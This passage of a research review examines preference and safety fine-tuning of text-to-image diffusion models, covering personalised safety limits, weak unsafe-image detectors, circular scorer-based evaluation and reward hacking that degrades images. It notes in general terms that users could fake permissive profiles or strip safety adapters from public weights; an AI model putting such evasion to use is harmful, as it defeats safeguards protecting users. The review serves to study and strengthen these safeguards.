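Its dataset, Sage, has 44,100 pairs and 1,000 simulated users. The researchers gave each user attributes such as age, gender, religion and health, and a language model inferred what that person would accept. Users can differ in seven categories, including violence and sexuality. The researchers excluded illegal activity, intellectual property infringement and political misinformation from the personalised training because they regard limits on them as universal.

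FLUX.1-dev drew a harmful and a safe version of each scene, and three rules then decided which was preferred:

| Prompt | User's limit | Preferred image |
|---|---|---|
| harmless | any | safe version |
| harmful | bans this content | safe version |
| harmful | allows this content | harmful version |

Training uses the Diffusion-DPO loss, with the profile as an extra input to both the model and the reference model. The original network stays frozen, and a small adapter turns the profile into an adjustment at the layers where the prompt influences the image. This adds about 6% to generation time and requires 16 KB of storage per user.

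The table gives results for SDXL. The most permissive test profile is a 35-year-old man who bans only non-consensual content, and the strictest is a five-year-old girl with all seven categories banned. Quality scores come from 10,000 COCO captions.

| SDXL with | Unsafe rate on Sage | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic score | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 58.0% | 28.39 | 5.90 | 36.04 |
| SafetyDPO | 46.5% | 26.09 | 5.37 | 36.13 |
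| PSA, most permissive profile | 39.0% | 30.21 | 6.05 | 36.36 |
| PSA, strictest profile | 9.6% | 28.71 | 5.51 | 34.30 |

The strict profile greatly lowers the unsafe rate, but its images are somewhat less attractive and match the prompt somewhat less closely. The paper attributes the higher quality under the permissive profile to relaxed limits, but this can't fully explain it, because untuned SDXL has no such limits and scores lower. More likely, the adapter learned from FLUX.1-dev's better pictures. The permissive profile also cut the unsafe rate by a third, although this user had banned almost nothing.

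A second test counted an image as a pass only if it avoided everything the user had banned and still showed what the user allowed. SDXL with PSA passed 68.4% of the time, and 65.2% of the time for users not in the training data. The best alternative, SafetyDPO with a language model rewriting each prompt for the user, passed 57.2% of the time. The rewriting often removed content the user allowed.

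### For and against personal limits

The argument for personal limits is that one threshold will be wrong for many people. For example, a single threshold can't suit both a medical teacher who needs accurate anatomy that a general filter may treat as explicit and a parent who wants a child to see less than that filter allows.

A user's profile may be wrong. A language model invented PSA's users, and real people's limits can be inconsistent or change over time. Inferring someone's limits from their religion or health also invites stereotyping. The paper acknowledges this and recommends that users set their own limits. Its ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 supports this recommendation. Training with only a list of banned and allowed categories cut the unsafe rate from 78.5% to 29.4%, as judged by a vision-language model. Training with only personal attributes cut it to 51.2%, and training with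 both cut it to 26.6%.

The test behind the pass rates is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4.1-mini both inferred the invented users' preferences and judged whether the images fit them. However, its judgments agreed with those of human experts in 84.2% of 120 sampled cases.

Misuse is a more serious objection. People could claim a permissive profile that isn't theirs, and under the third row of the rules, training moves the model toward harmful pictures. The paper proposes a fixed ban for all users on some content, such as sexual images of children, with personal settings applying only to the rest. Some other safeguard would have to enforce that ban, since PSA's personalised training leaves out the universal categories. A service that controls its own model could do this, but if the weights are public, anyone can change the profile or remove the adapter.

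### Safety training in 2026

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) does safety training online, using images the model generates during training and comparing them in groups as Flow-GRPO does. The scores come from CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared space, where the method represents safety as a direction. This avoids training a separate judge of safe and unsafe images. The paper claims consistently better results than supervised fine-tuning and offline preference training on standard safety benchmarks, with quality preserved for harmless concepts. Because the model is trained on CLIP-based safety scores, tests using judges unrelated to CLIP would be the most convincing.

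*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) compares its method with untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts from three collections, including I2P. In the published examples, the original model generates explicit content and the new one generates safe alternatives. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often the method succeeds.

The revised 2026 MaPO study remains more informative about what negative examples add, because its safety experiment included training on preferred images alone.

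### What detectors miss

An unsafe rate counts only the images that a detector recognises as unsafe. NudeNet looks for exposed body parts, so it can't detect hatred or cruelty. Q16 is broader, but *Personalized Safety Alignment* found that the two together did poorly outside the usual categories. Measured against human judgements, their F1 score (from 0 to 1, lowered by both missed images and false alarms) was 0.88 on ordinary unsafe images but only 0.61 on a set with harder cases such as propaganda and political misinformation. A vision-language model scored 0.94 and 0.89 on the same two sets. On images that untuned SDXL generated from the Sage prompts, the two older detectors gave an unsafe rate of 58%, and the vision-language model gave 84%.

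Detectors also raise false alarms. Liu and colleagues measured an "unsafe" rate of 6% with ordinary COCO captions. AlignGuard's 7% on harmful prompts is therefore close to the same detectors' rate for everyday scenes, and differences below that level may mean little.

Broken images can also pass as safe. In one of DUO's tests, the outputs counted as successful defences were completely corrupted. The detector correctly found no nudity in them, but a user would not call them safe alternatives.

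### Why the ability may remain

Even when each image has a low chance of being unsafe, repeated attempts can make at least one unsafe image likely. If 7% of outputs are truly unsafe and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 attempts is $1-0.93^{20}$, or about 77%.

The rate also depends on the prompts. Under PSA's strictest profile, the vision-language model flagged 12.4% of SDXL's images for concepts in the training data, but 35.2% for 21 harmful concepts that were not. For SafetyDPO the figures were 48.5% and 62.1%. Both unseen-concept rates were below untuned SDXL's 85.5%, so some of the training carried over, but the tuned models could still produce much of what they had been trained to avoid.

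One reason is that the first part of AlignGuard's loss links harmful captions to safe pictures, which can succeed while the knowledge needed to draw the harmful picture stays in the network. Park and colleagues criticize text-based erasure methods for this, and designed DUO to remove the visual features themselves. Even then, a higher denoising error on the unsafe training images doesn't guarantee that the model can no longer make similar ones.

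People with access to the weights can also undo the training. PSA leaves the original network intact beneath its adapter. Liu and colleagues recommend merging their LoRA matrices into the weights before release, so that nobody can simply delete them, but they acknowledge that retraining could still reverse the effect.

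## What the quality scores can and cannot show

Most of the quality results so far are average scores from PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward or an aesthetic scorer. These networks predict human ratings, so a higher score means better images only to the extent that the predictions are accurate. The predictions are least reliable when the scorer and the image model were trained on the same data, or when the image model was trained to increase the score.

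### Training and testing on the same source

If a model is trained on Pick-a-Pic pairs and then graded with PickScore on Pick-a-Pic prompts, a higher score shows that the model learned the dataset's preferences, but it is weak evidence that other people share them. PickScore learned from the same users' choices. If those users tended to choose vivid colours, the image model learns to produce vivid colours and PickScore learns to reward them, so the score rises whether or not anyone else would prefer the pictures.

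Training and evaluation overlap more in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, by Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024). Their method, SPO, generates several candidates at a denoising step and trains the model to favour the best over the worst. To rank the candidates, they used a version of PickScore that they had fine-tuned on noisy Pick-a-Pic images. They then tested the trained model on Pick-a-Pic prompts, with PickScore as one of the metrics.

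On SDXL, SPO beat Diffusion-DPO by 0.42 points on PickScore and by 2.49 on HPSv2. Human raters saw much less of a difference. Ten of them compared 300 pairs of images and chose SPO's 52.8% of the time overall, apparently against Diffusion-DPO, and 58.3% for visual appeal. On GenEval, which checks objects and their arrangement, SPO scored lower than Diffusion-DPO, at 55.20 against 59.58. SPO is designed to improve appearance, so its lead in visual appeal is a real success, but the automatic scores suggested a much larger general improvement.

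Evaluation is most circular when the reward used for training is also used for testing, as a video experiment by Wang and colleagues shows. They started from VADER, which tunes a video model by following a reward model's gradient, and added negative models trained on different reversed rewards. The table gives each version's average win rate against the others. The models were trained on prompts about animals and tested on prompts about people.

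| Reward behind the negative model | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no negative model | 61.5 | 51.7 | 46.4 | 34.2 |
| PickScore | 39.6 | 51.7 | 55.7 | 89.1 |
| HPSv2 and aesthetic score | 97.9 | 87.0 | 64.6 | 48.3 |

Each version did best on the scores it had trained on. ImageReward is the fairest measure because neither negative model trained on it. It improved in both cases, but by far less than the scores used for training.

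HPSv2 is a more independent test than PickScore for models trained on Pick-a-Pic, because PickScore was trained on that same dataset, while HPSv2's makers collected their own data. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) reports 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs of images. But HPSv2, PickScore and the usual aesthetic scorer all build on CLIP, so they may miss the same flaws. A rise in all three is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than a rise in three independent scores would be.

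### Two tables that disagree

Published tables can disagree even on whether a method helps. These are HPSv2 scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts:

| Source | Untuned | Diffusion-DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, main table | 26.84 | 25.05 | −1.79 |
| Tee and colleagues | 26.24 ± 0.14 | 26.55 ± 0.04 | +0.31 |
| Liang and colleagues | 23.79 | 25.05 | +1.26 |

The drop in the top row is almost certainly an artifact of comparing scores from two different setups. Wang and colleagues' four scores for Diffusion-DPO are identical to Liang and colleagues': 20.98 on PickScore, 25.05 on HPSv2, 0.1115 on ImageReward and 5.505 for aesthetics. Wang and colleagues mark two neighbouring rows as copied from Liang and colleagues' paper, but not the Diffusion-DPO row. They measured the untuned model themselves.

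Their appendix supports this reading. It reports an HPSv2 score of 27.17 for a Diffusion-DPO model they trained themselves and 27.19 in a separate comparison, presumably for the released weights, so the difference in checkpoints hardly matters. Both scores are about 0.3 above their score for the untuned model, which agrees with Tee and colleagues. The copied row also explains the low ImageReward baseline of 0.11, which made the gain from a negative model look too large.

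The untuned model scores 23.79 in one paper and over 26 in the other two. Fewer sampling steps and weaker guidance may explain part of the gap. Liang and colleagues used 500 prompts, 20 steps and a guidance scale of 5, while Tee and colleagues used 50 steps, a scale of 7.5 and four random seeds, with 2,000 images per model. Random seeds can't account for a gap of more than two points when the interval is ±0.14. The choice of solver, the numerical rule for taking each step, probably can't either, because Diff-SNPO scored between 27.22 and 27.25 with all four solvers that Tee and colleagues tried.

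The version of the scorer could matter more. The HPSv2 software offers versions 2.0 and 2.1, but the tables label the score only as HPSv2. Liang and colleagues' scores range from 23.79 for untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 29.31 for SDXL with Diffusion-DPO, while Tee and colleagues' scores for the same two systems are 26.24 and 28.09. The wider range resembles that of Lu and colleagues' HPSv2.1 results, which went from 23.61 to 30.06 on different prompts. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Liang and colleagues used version 2.1.

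The setup can also determine which method looks better. SPO led Diffusion-DPO by 2.49 points on SDXL, but when Wang and colleagues tested the released weights of both, each scored 28.58. Readers can therefore compare scores within one table if the same people measured every row in the same way, but not across papers.

Even within a table, small differences are often noise. For SDXL with Diffusion-DPO, Tee and colleagues report a 95% interval of ±0.07 on ImageReward across four seeds. Many papers report smaller gains on this score, of 0.01 to 0.05, from a single run. The seeds appear to vary only the generated images and not the training run, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

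### A better average with as many bad images

An average score, a win rate and a count of failures measure different things. In this invented example, three models each generate one image for each of the same five prompts, and a score below 3 means the image is unacceptable. The win rate is against the untuned model, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Model | Scores on the five prompts | Average | Win rate | Unacceptable |
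|---|---|---|---|---|
| untuned | 2, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 5.2 | – | 1 in 5 |
| model A | 2, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 6.0 | 90% | 1 in 5 |
| model B | 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 5.8 | 60% | none |

Model A improved every image except the broken one, while model B fixed the broken image and left the others unchanged. Model A is therefore the better choice for making pictures more attractive, and model B is better for preventing broken ones. However, most papers on learning from dispreferred images report only the average and the win rate, and model A scores higher on both.

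Average scores and win rates can also show different amounts of improvement. Wang and colleagues trained Diffusion-DPO for 16,000 updates and then added a negative model. The average ImageReward rose from 0.384 to 0.412, but the new images won only 50.2% of comparisons, so the average must have risen because the gains were larger than the losses. On PickScore, the same change won 80.6% of comparisons. A win rate doesn't measure the size of each improvement, so a model can reach a high win rate by making nearly every image very slightly better.

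Tee and colleagues measured the difference directly for unsafe images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, then estimated how likely each model was to produce inappropriate images from harmful prompts. They repeated the test after fine-tuning on CoProV2, a dataset of paired safe and unsafe images made for AlignGuard.

| Method | ImageReward after Pick-a-Pic | Inappropriate after Pick-a-Pic | Inappropriate after CoProV2 |
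|---|---|---|---|
| untuned | 0.12 | 0.43 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Diffusion-NPO | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Diff-SNPO | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

After training on Pick-a-Pic, Diff-SNPO had by far the best average quality, but it was somewhat more likely than the untuned model to produce inappropriate images. Tee and colleagues attribute the increase to unsafe pictures among Pick-a-Pic's preferred images. With training pairs chosen for safety, the same three methods cut the rate to well under half. In these experiments, the content of the negative examples mattered far more than the choice of loss.

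### Defects that scorers overlook

Counting failures requires a way to recognise them, and the common scorers are poor at this. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair shared a prompt, but one image was clean and the other had a visible defect, such as a distorted object or a duplicated limb. The table shows how often each scorer rated the clean image higher, with ties counted as half.

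| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| aesthetic score | 0.42 |
| HPSv2 | 0.53 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 |

HPSv2 did about as well as chance, and the aesthetic scorer tended to score the defective image higher. The test did not include PickScore. UnifiedReward, a scorer built on a language model that can read images, gave both images the same score in 92 pairs. Hong, Kao and colleagues' own scorer, ArtifactReward, uses a vision-language model to answer whether a picture has unrealistic artefacts. They tuned the wording of the question on about 200 labelled images, so its result may be inflated if those images overlap with the test pairs.

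This is a serious limitation for research on ugly and distorted images. A method could halve the number of mangled hands without changing its HPSv2 average much, or raise the average while producing just as many mangled hands. The pairs were selected for this test, and a scorer might do better on more severe defects, but the results don't support treating a higher HPSv2 score as evidence of fewer deformities.

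### Reward hacking

Training a model directly on a score can raise the score while making the images worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines this reward hacking as an increase in reward when humans judge the images to be of lower quality or to have undesirable patterns.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that when FLUX.1-dev was trained online on HPSv2, the score kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160, with severe oversaturation. The paper attributes the collapse to group-based methods such as GRPO, which subtract the group's average score from each image's score and divide by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.299, 0.300 and 0.301 then become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, just as scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would. So when the scores in a group are nearly equal, the model still trains at full strength on differences that may be noise.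 Pref-GRPO compares images with each other instead of scoring each one separately. This kept the rewards in each group more spread out and, according to the paper, preserved FLUX's original style.

Hong, Kao and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which generates images piece by piece like a language model and is not a diffusion model. Their results are still useful because they used HPSv2 as the reward but a separate model, GPT-4o, to rate the outcome on the WISE benchmark.

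| Janus-Pro | Realism | Aesthetics | Consistency with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, untuned | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.242 |
| 1B, HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.296 |
| 7B, untuned | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.434 |
| 7B, HPSv2 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.416 |
| 7B, HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.426 |

Training on HPSv2 improved the small model in every respect. It made the large model's pictures more attractive but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism above its original level but removed most of the aesthetic gain. Even a flawed reward may help a weak model because it has enough room to improve, while a stronger model has more existing quality that the reward could damage.

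The usual safeguard against reward hacking is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, but it may only delay the hacking. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compared runs with and without the penalty once they had reached similar rewards, and found similar hacking in both. At the same training step, a penalised run can look safer only because it has gained less reward. Adding a second reward worked better in the paper's experiments. Training on GenEval alone tended to remove backgrounds, while adding a human-preference score kept the requested objects and produced richer scenes.

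Offline training on pairs doesn't query a reward, so it offers fewer chances for this kind of exploitation, but it can still overfit to whatever the preferred images have in common. Fu and colleagues found that image quality could deteriorate during ordinary Diffusion-DPO training while the preference margin was still growing, so a growing margin, like a rising reward, isn't reliable evidence of better images.

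### Loss of variety

The scorers above rate one image at a time, so they could not detect a model that raised its average score by generating its best image repeatedly. Preference rewards do seem to push models towards repetition. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that images tend to converge on recurring styles, colours and templates that the reward model scores highly.

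*GARDO* (2025) treats reduced diversity as a major consequence of reward hacking and measures it within each group of generated images. A separate vision network, DINOv3, turns image $i$ into a list of features $e_i$, and the image's diversity is its distance from its nearest neighbour:

$$d_i=\min_{j\neq i}\left(1-\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}\right)$$

If the most similar other image has a cosine similarity of 0.95, $d_i$ is 0.05, and if that similarity is only 0.6, $d_i$ is 0.4. GARDO multiplies the push toward an above-average image by $d_i$, so the more unusual of these two images counts eight times as much. Images that score below average get no bonus for being unusual, which keeps the model from learning to produce strange pictures that score poorly.

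Comparisons of diversity are only fair at the same level of reward, because a model that has barely changed keeps its original diversity. *iADD* (2026) therefore measures diversity with the reward held at 0.38, and reward with diversity held at 1.285. Its method outperformed a version with a penalty for departing from the reference model, although the penalty did reduce reward hacking. Holding one score fixed is a good way to compare models, but these experiments used Stable Diffusion and mostly CLIP-based rewards, so they are limited evidence of how other rewards behave.

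All of this evidence comes from training on explicit rewards. The tables from Liang, Wang and Tee and their colleagues have no column for variety, so they can't show whether the highest-scoring models also produced more repetitive outputs. Jiang and colleagues' study of preference-guided diffusion did measure variety.

### How much the human tests can settle

Human raters avoid most of these problems, but the studies are small and few of them isolate the effect of negative examples.

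| Method tested | Base model | Size of the test | Compared with training on preferred images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-KTO | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 100 prompts, 300 responses | yes |
| D3PO | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 300 prompts, 5 raters | yes |
| Diffusion-NPO | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, DreamShaper | 15 people, 750 votes | no |
| SPO | SDXL | 10 people, 300 pairs | no |
| Diffusion-DPO | Stable Diffusion 3 | 128 prompts, about 3 votes each | no |

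A result near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 300 independent votes, and about 4 with 750. SPO's percentages are consistent with 3,000 votes, ten for each pair, but votes on the same two pictures are not independent, so its 52.8% is hard to distinguish from an even split. For Diffusion-NPO, the 750 votes amount to roughly 250 per base model, and raters did not choose an overall winner.

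Two studies included a baseline trained only on preferred images. In both, the winning method differed from that baseline in more than its use of rejected images.

Votes between pairs of images also don't show how many of the images were unacceptable. To measure that, people would have to label many images one at a time. For an 80% chance of a statistically clear result, detecting a fall in deformed images from 10% to 5% takes about 430 labelled images per model, and detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700. That is little work compared with the hundreds of thousands of choices in Pick-a-Pic.

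### Evidence on newer models

Nearly all the detailed comparisons of pairwise losses use Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which have about 0.9 billion and 3 billion parameters. The image experiments for Diffusion-NPO and Diff-SNPO also used only these two model families. SPO needs sampling steps with some randomness, so, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, it can't be applied directly to flow models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

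There is some evidence on newer systems, but less of it. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe direct preference optimization as the basis for strong open models like Stable Diffusion 3. Fu and colleagues also tested their safeguard on Ovis-U1, a model that both generates and edits images. Most of the online methods were developed on Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX, but those studies mainly measure which method reaches a high reward fastest and seldom include a comparison with training on good images alone.

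The older scorers may also be less reliable for newer models. PickScore was trained on the output of 2023 generators, so it has to extrapolate when it ranks two pictures from a much better system. *HPSv3* identifies limited data coverage as a weakness of existing scorers. Its training data has 1.17 million comparisons and includes images from recent generators as well as real photographs. Rescoring the published Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL models with a scorer like HPSv3 would be an easy check on the older results, provided the people doing it also counted the failures.
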